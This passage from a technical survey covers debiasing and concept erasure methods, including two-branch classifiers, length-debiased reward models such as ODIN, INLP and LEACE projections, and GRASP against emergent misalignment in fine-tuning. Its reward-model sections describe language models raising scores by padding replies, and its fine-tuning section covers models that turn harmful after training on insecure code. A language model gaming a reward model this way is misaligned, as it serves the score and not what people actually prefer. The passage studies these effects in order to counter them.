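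*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reran both methods. On Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, the two-branch method reached 80.0% and LfF 76.8%, a lead of about 3 points, compared with almost 20 in the 2021 results. LfF was ahead on BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions, by 65.2% to 62.1%, and on Dogs & Cats with 1% exceptions, by 71.7% to 65.7%. In Dogs & Cats, the animal is the core feature and its colour the spurious one. The 2022 figures average the best test accuracy from each of five runs, while the 2021 figures are averages over three runs, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Still, the rerun gives little reason to think that swapping codes improves on reweighting for photographs.

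The 2021 paper acknowledges that learning completely separated representations remains challenging. It attributes this to the scarcity of exceptions and the complex correlations between attributes such as age and gender in real images, and says that full separation may require components designed for a particular spurious feature. Park, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, object that methods of this kind don't explicitly supervise which features the network should focus on. Their method compares a typical image with a likely exception from the same class, looks for shared image regions that help identify the class, and strengthens those regions during training.

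### Core features in the spurious branch

The core feature can also leak into the spurious branch. That branch is trained on the exceptions too, and it can classify them correctly only by learning the core feature or memorising them. Generalised cross-entropy reduces the exceptions' influence but does not remove it.

Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of the biased network in LfF, which has the same role and loss as the spurious branch. In the training sets, 1% of the images were bias-conflicting, meaning that they were exceptions to the correlation between the spurious feature and the class. The test sets for BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats contained only bias-conflicting images, and both datasets have two classes, so a network that used only the spurious feature would score about zero. The biased network scored 55.8% on BFFHQ and 36.3% on Dogs & Cats. It scored 99.5% and 96.2% on test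 images with the same correlation as the training set, so it was not simply guessing.

On BFFHQ, the network meant to represent gender agreed with age more often than with gender when the two conflicted. This makes it more likely that the earlier two-branch method's 49% also came from a mixture of gender and age. According to the supplement of the 2022 paper, biased networks gradually learn the core feature. Blocking the other head's gradients cannot prevent this, because the branch learns the core feature from its own loss.

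Such leakage also weakens the training of the core branch, because the images most useful for learning the core feature get less weight. In the example of the green zero, the spurious head gave the correct label a probability of 0.02, and the image had a weight of 0.76. If the spurious head learned enough about digits to raise that probability to 0.5, the weight would fall to 0.37.

The remedy in the 2022 paper removes likely exceptions from the spurious branch's training data. Five networks first train briefly with the generalised cross-entropy. An image stays in the data if at least three of them give its label a probability of 0.99 or more. On BFFHQ, this kept 92% of the bias-aligned images and 24% of the exceptions. The biased network's accuracy on exceptions fell from 55.8% to 38.0% on BFFHQ and from 36.3% to 13.4% on Dogs & Cats. With the filter, the two-branch method's accuracy rose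 from 66.0% to 73.5% on BFFHQ and from 65.7% to 80.7% on Dogs & Cats.

Keeping core features out of the spurious branch therefore helped more on these photographs than swapping codes did. But 38% is still far from zero, and the filter does not directly address spurious features in the core branch.

### A quality head and a length head

The same idea appears in *reward models*, which score the replies of a language model. Developers train them on pairs of replies to the same prompt, each labeled with the reply a person preferred. The usual loss models the probability that reply $y_w$ is preferred to reply $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model then learns to write replies with high scores. People often prefer longer replies, so a reward model can learn to reward length, and the language model can raise its score by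 padding its replies.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads on one shared representation $h$. One computes a quality score $r_Q=w_Q\cdot h$ and the other a length score $r_L=w_L\cdot h$. The sum of the two has to predict the human preferences. Two more terms in the loss are meant to separate the scores:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q,L)\big|-\rho(r_L,L)\qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_Q\cdot w_L|,$$

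where $L$ is the length of the reply and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch. The first term pushes the correlation between quality score and length to zero and makes the length score follow length. The second makes the heads' weight vectors perpendicular. The language model then trains on the quality score alone.

Nothing else stops the quality head from using length. A score can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it, and perpendicular heads can both use directions of $h$ that mix quality and length. The method here does at least have a record of the spurious feature, which the method of Lee and colleagues lacks.

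The correlation between score and length nearly vanished. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how far two rankings agree, fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on new preference pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results differ when the test pairs are separated by which reply was longer.

| Reward model | Correct when the preferred reply is longer | Correct when the rejected reply is longer |
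|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, without perpendicular heads | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN's accuracies are more balanced, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a gap of 37 points remains. People preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the quality head scored the longer reply higher in about 73% of pairs ($0.66\times0.824+0.34\times0.546$), compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The quality head therefore scored longer replies higher more often than people preferred them, even though it had almost no correlation with length.

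One possible explanation is that the penalty compares replies to different prompts, whereas a preference pair has two replies to the same prompt. Write the length of a reply as $L=m+d$, where $m$ is the typical length for its prompt and $d$ is the deviation of this reply from it. Suppose $m$ and $d$ are independent, with standard deviations of 200 and 100 words, and let the quality score be $r_Q=d-0.25\,m$. Then

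$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_Q,L)=\mathrm{Var}(d)-0.25\,\mathrm{Var}(m)=10{,}000-10{,}000=0.$$

Both replies in a pair have the same $m$, so the term $-0.25\,m$ cancels when their scores are compared. The longer reply therefore always has the higher score, and the term does not affect the preference loss. ODIN computes the correlation separately for preferred and rejected replies, but this score passes both tests if the deviations vary equally in the two groups and remain independent of $m$. A language model in training chooses between replies to the same prompt, so it can exploit this hidden preference for longer replies.

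The gap could also arise because longer replies may contain more useful detail, in which case a head that measured real quality would score them higher too. Detail would then play the same role as in Veitch and colleagues' example of reviews, where enthusiasm produces detail and readers value it. The preference data cannot show how much of the gap is due to each cause.

ODIN reduced padding. With GPT-4 as the judge, language models trained on its quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model at the same length, once replies were at least 210 tokens long. Human raters in a small study also preferred the ODIN-trained models. Reducing padding is useful, and it does not require the two heads to contain separate features.

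### Later reward models

ODIN needs someone to name the spurious feature in advance, and removing length leaves other spurious features in place. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found few suitable methods to compare with in a test of flattery, because other methods mainly targeted length or had no public code. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models score close to random guessing when the test controls for style.

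Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the feature. They encode $h$ as a causal part $z_C$ and a non-causal part $z_S$, and feed only $z_C$ to the reward head. A decoder is trained to reconstruct $h$ from both parts. An adversary is trained to predict the human preference from $z_S$, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. $z_C$ has no such adversary, only a penalty on how much information it carries.

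These constraints may work against the intended division. If people usually prefer longer replies, the adversary can use any trace of length in $z_S$ to predict preference. Training then pushes the encoder to remove length from $z_S$, but the decoder still needs length to reconstruct $h$. That leaves $z_C$ to carry it, and $z_C$ feeds the reward. The information penalty discourages storing length in $z_C$, but it discourages storing useful features there too.

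The measured rewards were nevertheless robust. In one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred and 20% of the rejected replies in the training data. When only one reply in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both preferred and rejected replies. Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy on test data from the same source fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for theirs. In another test, their model's average reward hardly changed with reply length on mathematical problems, although this test also pooled replies to different prompts. Both tests measure the reward and not the contents of $z_C$, so $z_C$ could still contain length or the phrase if the head gives them little weight.

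Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, require the core part to be statistically independent of a record of the spurious attribute, rather than only uncorrelated with it. They prove that the core part is then identifiable under further assumptions about the data. They define the core part as the largest set of hidden features independent of that attribute, so if the attribute is length, the core part would exclude useful detail that depends on length. On synthetic data, regressions in both directions between the true and learned core features explained 83% of the variance on average, where perfect recovery would give 100%.

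Their results on shoe reviews also show leakage into the spurious part. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. At test, the link between topic and sentiment ranged from the same as in training to completely reversed. A reward model that used only the topic should be wrong almost every time under full reversal, but the accuracy of a model trained only on the spurious part never fell below 53%. This model still relied on the topic more than a model trained on the core part did, averaging 0.40 against 0.15 on a measure of that reliance. So the spurious part probably contained both topic and sentiment. This does not contradict the theorem, because Ng and colleagues do not aim to identify the spurious part. The model trained on the core part had a worst accuracy of 60%, better than the 31% of an ordinary reward model but only 11 points above random scores.

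Because the difference between a preferred and a rejected reply can reflect several attributes at once, such as length and confidence, *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen coordinates to follow named attributes. It uses rewritten replies to set the direction of each coordinate. For example, lengthened and shortened versions of a reply show which direction of the length coordinate means "longer". A separate term captures changes common to all the rewrites, so that the named coordinates do not absorb them.

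## What removing a subspace achieves

Two-branch methods try to separate the features while the encoder is still learning, whereas subspace removal works on a frozen representation and requires a label for the spurious feature in each training example. It deletes the directions from which a linear classifier can predict that feature. Because the labels identify the spurious feature, the method doesn't have to determine which feature is core. Whether the core feature survives depends on which directions are removed and how strongly the two features are correlated.

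### Iterative null-space projection

A widely used version is *iterative null-space projection* (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the spurious concept from the representation $z$, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result $w$.
2. Replace every $z$ by $z'=z-(w\cdot z)\,w$. This deletes the component along $w$, so the probe now gives every example the same score.
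3. Train a new probe on $z'$ and project again, until no probe beats guessing or the main classifier's accuracy drops.

The procedure does what it should if $w$ points along the spurious feature alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it can point elsewhere even in a setting that favours the probe. Their Lemma 3.1 makes these assumptions:

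- The representation is frozen, centred at zero and already separated into a core block and a spurious block.
- A linear function of the spurious block alone predicts the concept perfectly on the training data.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the spurious block, a linear function of the core block also predicts the concept.

The lemma concerns the *maximum-margin* probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under these assumptions, this probe gives the core features some weight, although it could reach perfect accuracy without them. Under mild conditions, logistic regression trained indefinitely on separable data approaches the same solution.

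Six made-up images show why. Let $c$ describe the bird (positive for waterbirds) and $s$ the background (positive for water). The table lists three waterbirds, and the other three images are landbirds with the signs of both $c$ and $s$ reversed, such as $(-1,-2)$.

| Image $(c,s)$ | Background | Score $0.6c+0.8s$ | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | Water | 1.0 | $(0,\,0)$ |
| $(1,\,2)$ | Water | 2.2 | $(-0.32,\,0.24)$ |
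| $(1,\,-2)$ | Land | −1.0 | $(1.6,\,-1.2)$ |

A probe that uses only $s$ classifies all six backgrounds correctly. The images nearest its decision boundary are $(0.6,0.8)$ and its mirror image, both at a distance of 0.8, and in both the bird matches the background. If we tilt the probe by a small angle $\theta$ towards the bird axis, their distance becomes $0.8\cos\theta+0.6\sin\theta$. The cosine term falls by about $0.4\,\theta^2$, but the sine term rises by about $0.6\,\theta$, so a slight tilt increases the distance. The best direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, where the smallest distance is 1.

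This tilt can occur even without an overall correlation between bird and background. Suppose we add the images $(0.6,-3)$ and $(-0.6,3)$. Bird and background now agree in four of the eight images, as often as expected by chance, and the average bird value is the same on both backgrounds. But the new images are far from the boundary, so the maximum-margin direction remains $(0.6,0.8)$.

### What projection does to separated features

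The last column of the table shows the first step of INLP. For the image $(1,2)$, the score is $w\cdot z=2.2$, so

$$z'=(1,2)-2.2\,(0.6,0.8)=(-0.32,\,0.24).$$

For $(1,-2)$ the score is −1, and the projection moves the image to $(1.6,-1.2)$. Both images had a bird value of 1, but now the waterbird on water has −0.32 and the waterbird on land has 1.6. A head that calls an image a waterbird when the first coordinate is positive classified both correctly before the projection and afterwards misclassifies only the one on water. The head is unchanged, but its output depends on the background because its input coordinate is now $0.64c-0.48s$.

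The projected images also still contain information about the background. They all lie on a single line, each at position $0.8c-0.6s$. The images with water backgrounds are at 0, −0.4 and −2, and those with land backgrounds are at 0, 0.4 and 2. A second probe can use this difference, but projecting out its direction moves all six images to $(0,0)$, which removes the information about both the bird and the background.

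Theorem 3.2 generalises both steps. If the first probe gives weight to both blocks, the projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo this. If it gives weight only to the core block, the projection damages the core features and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Each further projection shortens the representation if the new probe's direction is not a linear combination of earlier ones and the representation has a component along it. Enough such steps reduce the representation to zero. INLP can therefore destroy block separation that was present at the start.

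### Why an adversary can prefer a mixed direction

Adversarial removal trains the representation to help a classifier predict the label and to hinder an adversary from predicting the concept. Kumar and colleagues analyse a simple version in which only a linear layer on top of a frozen, separated representation can change.

Suppose this layer must reduce each of the six images to one number. If it outputs $c$, it removes the background completely, and the waterbird and landbird images nearest to the boundary are 0.6 away from it. If it outputs $(7c+s)/\sqrt{50}$, which includes some background, that distance is 0.71. With any threshold on either number, the adversary gets at most four of the six backgrounds right. Its accuracy is therefore no reason to choose $c$ over the mixed output, which gives the main classifier a larger margin.

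Theorem 3.3 shows that such a mixed layer exists whenever its assumptions about the margin points hold. Under further assumptions, which require the label and the concept to agree on these points, the mixed layer also has a lower combined training loss than the clean layer. The representation can therefore still contain the concept even when the adversary's accuracy is as low as possible. This is a fault of the objective, since the clean layer was available and the adversary's accuracy on it was no higher.

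### Experiments with rising correlation

The theorems assume separated features and linear maps, so Kumar and colleagues also tested both methods on ordinary text classifiers. They varied $\kappa$, the proportion of examples in which label and concept agree, where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. For INLP, they first trained a "clean" classifier on data in which the concept had only one value and so could not help predict the label. A sound removal method should not change this classifier's accuracy.

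| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove | Clean classifier after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% at every $\kappa$ |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Negation words | Chance, except at $\kappa=0.5$ |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention a user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% |

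In the synthetic data, accuracy fell sooner when $\kappa$ was higher. But it eventually reached 50% even at $\kappa=0.5$, where removing the concept need not reduce accuracy, so that part of the loss comes from repeated projection and not from the correlation. The synthetic result is also the easiest to interpret, because sentence length is irrelevant to whether a sentence contains a number word. In MultiNLI, negation is relevant to contradiction, so some loss of accuracy was arguably legitimate.

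Stopping early did not solve the problem. With $\kappa=0.8$, the synthetic classifier's accuracy began to fall at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any removal. An analyst who stopped at the first drop in accuracy would have kept a classifier that relied more on the concept than the original did.

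Adversarial removal did somewhat better on MultiNLI. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced reliance on negation, measured by accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, but did not come close to eliminating it. The probe's accuracy fell only to about $\kappa$, the level expected from core features alone, which could easily be mistaken for successful removal. On the tweets and the synthetic text, adversarial training did not significantly reduce reliance on the spurious feature. When the researchers applied it to a clean MultiNLI classifier, the classifier's reliance on negation rose from the seventh iteration onwards.

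### Linear erasure in closed form

The problem with INLP is that a probe can use many different directions to predict the concept. *LEACE* (2023) does not train a probe. It proves that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant if and only if the representation has the same mean for every value of the concept. This is equivalent to zero covariance between each coordinate and the concept, so averages are enough to calculate what to remove.

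Let $a$ be the covariance between the representation $h$ and a binary concept, let $\mu$ be the mean of $h$, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, assumed invertible. The LEACE eraser is then

$$r(h)=h-a\,\frac{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}.$$

LEACE maps the direction $a$ to zero in one step. Other linear maps do this too, but LEACE changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance. The same map is optimal however the directions are weighted.

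In the six-image example, the average water image is $(0.2,1.6)$ and the average land image is its negative, so $a$ is proportional to $(1,8)$. A linear map that sends this direction to zero can keep only $8c-s$ or a multiple of it. The three waterbirds have $8c-s$ values of 4, 6 and 10, and the three landbirds have −4, −6 and −10, so the sign still identifies the bird type in all six images. The water images have values 4, 6 and −10, which average zero as required.

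But the two waterbirds with $c=1$ are now at 6 and 10, so some mixing remains. Because of the correlation, the average bird value differs between backgrounds, and the eraser cannot equalize the means without changing $c$. In the balanced set of eight images, the average bird values are equal, $a$ points along the background axis, and the eraser keeps exactly $c$. INLP with a maximum-margin probe would still use the tilted direction there. The sign change in INLP's first step is therefore avoidable, but the smaller distortion in the six images is necessary to make the means equal.

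The closed form also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When *LEACE* erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model, the rank of the representation fell by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank by 360, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. A drop in performance after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the model was using the erased concept.

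Another test used short biographies, with gender as the concept to erase and profession as the label to predict. LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Training a new head on the erased representation raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. Making gender linearly unreadable across the biographies as a whole evidently didn't equalise the new head's recognition rates for men and women within each profession.

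### What nonlinear readers recover

A representation can have equal means and still contain the concept in full, as the product code for random signs did. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice by erasing attributes from four image encoders' representations of CelebA faces. They averaged the results over 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. They reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a reader ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 means guessing.

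A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, which the method's construction guarantees for any dataset. On new faces, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. LEACE almost completely prevented linear probes from recovering the attributes but barely affected nonlinear ones.

*LEACE* does not guarantee that the concept is hidden from nonlinear predictors. It conjectures that hiding the concept from all of them without destroying other information is intractable unless we know in detail how the data were generated, because a representation could in principle encode the concept cryptographically.

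### What correlation costs any eraser

Better statistics cannot remove every cost. Let $Y$ be the binary label and $S$ the concept, and let $h'$ be the erased representation. With $q=\Pr(Y=1)$, $\rho_y=\Pr(S=1\mid Y=y)$ and $\mu'_y$ for the mean of $h'$ in class $y$, the law of total covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h',S)=(1-q)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h',S\mid Y{=}0)+q\,\mathrm{Cov}(h',S\mid Y{=}1)+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu'_1-\mu'_0).$$

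Linear erasure sets the left-hand side to zero. If label and concept are correlated and the class means still differ, the last term is not zero, so the rest of the right-hand side must cancel it. The concept must therefore remain linearly readable within at least one class. This argument depends only on the erased representation, so it applies to every method that makes the concept linearly unreadable overall.

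In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of photographs with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land backgrounds. A perfect bird score, 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, therefore averages 0.85 on water and 0.016 on land. An eraser that equalises these means without changing the separation between birds on either background has to lower the score of every water image by about 0.84 relative to the land images. A waterbird on land then still scores 1, and a landbird on water scores −0.84. But a waterbird on water scores 0.16 and a landbird on land scores 0, so the two groups that make up 95% of the data are barely separated. Any noise in the scores would cause errors mainly between these two groups.

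The conflict remains even if the whole representation is independent of the concept. He and colleagues prove that if label and concept are correlated, no score computed from such a representation, linear or nonlinear, can both carry information about the label and be independent of the concept within each class. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information with the concept. It derives conditions under which this is possible and an upper bound on how much information about the input can remain.

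These limits apply to the data used to define the erasure. If one can fit the eraser to balanced data, erasing the concept no longer conflicts with keeping the label's signal on that data. Even then, the concept may stay readable within a class, because the covariances in the two classes can cancel each other, or because making the means equal removes little of the information that a nonlinear reader can use.

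### Erasing while protecting the task

One response is to require that erasure leave the task's linear signal in place. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for a projection $P$ with

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,S)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y),$$

and among these they choose the one that changes the representation least. They call the method SPLICE, while He and colleagues call it SPLINCE. It requires that the two covariances do not point in the same direction.

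Their Theorem 2 shows that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if one trains a new linear head without regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum. In the six-image example, both LEACE and SPLICE can keep only the combination $8c-s$. They may store it along different directions, but a new head can compensate. Protecting the covariance therefore makes a difference only if the head is frozen or regularised.

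In tests on biographies and toxic comments with a regularised head, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy grew as the correlation rose. Holsteg and colleagues also edited language models without retraining them, to remove occupational stereotypes but keep the gender that a word itself marks, as in "waitress". In the original Llama 2 7B, one more unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and one more unit of factual gender score multiplied them by 15.71. These factors were 0.85 and 12.14 after LEACE, and 0.79 and 24.27 after SPLICE. SPLICE therefore made the factual effect much larger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same.

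He and colleagues change the target of erasure instead. Their TC-LEACE removes the concept's linear signal within each class of the task but allows whatever the class label itself reveals about the concept. They tested it on chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, and classifiers are known to use them as a shortcut. About 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs for one of their encoders, and its last row gives the better score from a linear and a nonlinear reader.

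| What the reader predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear reader | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear reader | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better reader | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, linear readers lost much of their ability to detect pneumothorax, mostly in the cases where the Waterbirds calculation would predict a loss. Treated cases had been easier to distinguish from healthy lungs than untreated ones, but they became harder after erasure. TC-LEACE avoided most of this loss with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. Some of its advantage could come from keeping the shortcut, but it also did better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

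Part of the remaining linear leakage was sampling error, because the fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, a linear reader still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The covariance equation predicts the leakage left after LEACE. On the CelebA pairs, most of which were only weakly correlated, TC-LEACE's advantage on the task was not significant in the planned test.

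### Nonlinear erasure

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) edit a trained representation so that nonlinear classifiers, as well as linear ones, fail to recover the erased concept. They edit it gradually and measure how much task information is lost as erasure proceeds. Their method achieved a better trade-off between erasing the concept and keeping task information than earlier methods did. Less task information was lost in representations from more capable models, where the features were already better separated, so successful erasure may depend heavily on the encoder.

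*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows what information is lost when concept and task overlap. In a simulation, one hidden factor depended on the concept to an adjustable degree, and the others were independent of it. As the dependence grew, leakage of the concept stayed at chance level and the independent factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the dependent factor became steadily harder to recover. This eraser avoided the broad damage that INLP caused, but it could not preserve a factor that carried largely the same information as the concept. If that factor is core, even an eraser that leaves independent factors intact will damage it.

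### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

The same question arises when a developer fine-tunes a language model on a narrow dataset. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, for example, can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. One remedy is to remove the direction that represents the unwanted concept from the model's activations, either during fine-tuning or whenever the fine-tuned model runs.

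Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that the original model may use this direction for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, leaves the concept in place and tries to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it. They first fine-tune normally and find the strongest single pattern $uv^\top$ in the change to each weight matrix. Then they start again from the original model and subtract from every gradient $g$ its component along this pattern:

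$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

They compared this with ablating the same directions in a small model fine-tuned on subtly wrong medical advice. In this test, giving bad medical advice is the task to retain, and harmful answers to general questions are the spurious effect. Task adherence is scored from 0 to 5.

| Method | Harmful general answers | Adherence to the task |
|---|---|---|
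| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Ablation when the model runs | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Ablation after fine-tuning suppressed the harmful answers but hurt task performance, much as erasure does when the deleted direction also carries core information. Ablation during fine-tuning did not hurt task performance, perhaps because the model could learn the task along other directions, but it reduced harmful answers by at most half. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the difference between 0.3% and 0.5% is about two answers.

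The model can also relearn the concept along directions that were not blocked. In a larger model fine-tuned on insecure code, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked updates along a direction found from labelled examples. After one pass through the data, 1.0% of the model's answers were harmful. After two, 9.8% were, and they attribute the rise to the model encoding the concept along new directions. With GRASP's own directions, the rate was zero after both two and three passes, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

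GRASP finds its direction without labels, so it needs an assumption about which pattern is spurious. Its theorem assumes that the spurious factor pushes the weights consistently in one direction, and much harder than the task does, while the task's influence is spread over many directions. If the task dominated the update, the method would block the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it.

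## Mixed coordinates in frozen representations

An alternative to removing the spurious feature from a frozen representation is to train a new head that doesn't rely on it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). They train a network in the ordinary way on the correlated data. They then freeze the representation, discard the head and fit a new linear one by logistic regression on a small dataset with groups of equal size.

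The table gives worst-group accuracies. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, retrains the whole network and puts extra weight on the groups with the highest loss, so it needs group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
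|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the balance of the second dataset. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the head brought no improvement over ordinary training when the new data were as unbalanced as the training data. They had expected new heads to do better partly because gradient descent favours a large margin on images the network has not seen, but their experiments did not support this.

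### Decoding core features from models that fail

DFR can work even when the original model gets every image in some group wrong. In a five-class version of Colored MNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues gave each class its own colour in 99.5% or 100% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was zero in both cases, but a new head raised it to 80.4% and 77.3%, respectively. A network trained on data without this correlation between colour and class reached 94.5%.

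The same held for Dominoes images when the digit in the spurious half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images. A new head could then classify the core half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the new head did well if the core half showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

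A control experiment limits what the perfect-match results show. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the spurious digits alone, then fitted new heads to full Dominoes images. These heads reached 92.5% for 7 against 9, 92.1% for coats against dresses and 61.4% for cars against trucks. Training on the full images did clearly better only for 7 against 9, where it reached 99%. So a head may be able to decode the core feature because general-purpose image features already encode it, rather than because the network learned it from the correlated data.

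Pretraining is one source of such features. Without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, but it reached 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, also found that architecture and pretraining strongly affect how well a new head can decode the core features. Ordinary training produced representations about as good for this as methods designed for robustness did.

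### Two kinds of mixture

Whether a new head can ignore the spurious feature depends on how the representation stores it. Let $c$ be a core feature and $s$ a spurious one, and suppose the representation has the coordinates

$$z_1=c+s,\qquad z_2=c-s.$$

Both coordinates are mixed, but $\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2=c$, so a linear head can recover the core feature exactly. The same is true of any invertible linear mixture, because the head's weights can include the inverse. DFR's success therefore does not show that the core and spurious features have separate coordinates, as expected from the fibre criterion.

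Suppose the representation has only the coordinate $c+s$. A linear head can only scale and shift it, so the output changes with $s$ as much as with $c$. If each feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, the coordinate is 0 whenever they disagree. No head can then distinguish $c=+1, s=-1$ from $c=-1, s=+1$, no matter how much balanced data it is trained on.

A nonlinear head can sometimes recover the core feature when a linear head cannot. If $s$ is $+3$ or $-3$ instead, $c+s$ takes the values 4, 2, −2 and −4, and each value determines both features. The core feature is positive at 4 and −2 and negative at 2 and −4, so a linear head, which applies a single threshold to $c+s$, gets at most three of the four combinations right.

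Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two nearly independently, but the result fits either kind of mixture, because $c+s$ is also such a sum.

### Noise, regularisation and scarce balanced data

Real representations fall between the two cases. Suppose the coordinates are $z_1=c+s$ and $z_2=c+0.8s$. A head can still recover the core feature exactly, since $5z_2-4z_1=c$, but only with large weights of opposite sign. If each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 0.01, the noise in this head's output has variance $(25+16)\times0.01=0.41$.

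The table shows the linear head with the lowest mean squared error in predicting $c$, given unlimited balanced data. The two features are independent with variance 1, and every coordinate has the same noise.

| Coordinates | Output of the best head, apart from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $c+s$ and $c-s$ | $0.995c$ | 0.005 |
| $c+s$ and $c+0.8s$ | $0.784c+0.235s$ | 0.216 |
| $c+s$ alone | $0.498c+0.498s$ | 0.502 |

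In the middle row, the best head keeps some of the spurious feature because cancelling it completely would amplify the noise too much. Regularisation can have the same effect without any noise. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the expected squared error of a head with weights $w$, which is the same term that a penalty on the squared weights adds. With noiseless coordinates, a penalty of $0.01\lVert w\rVert^2$ would therefore produce the same three heads.

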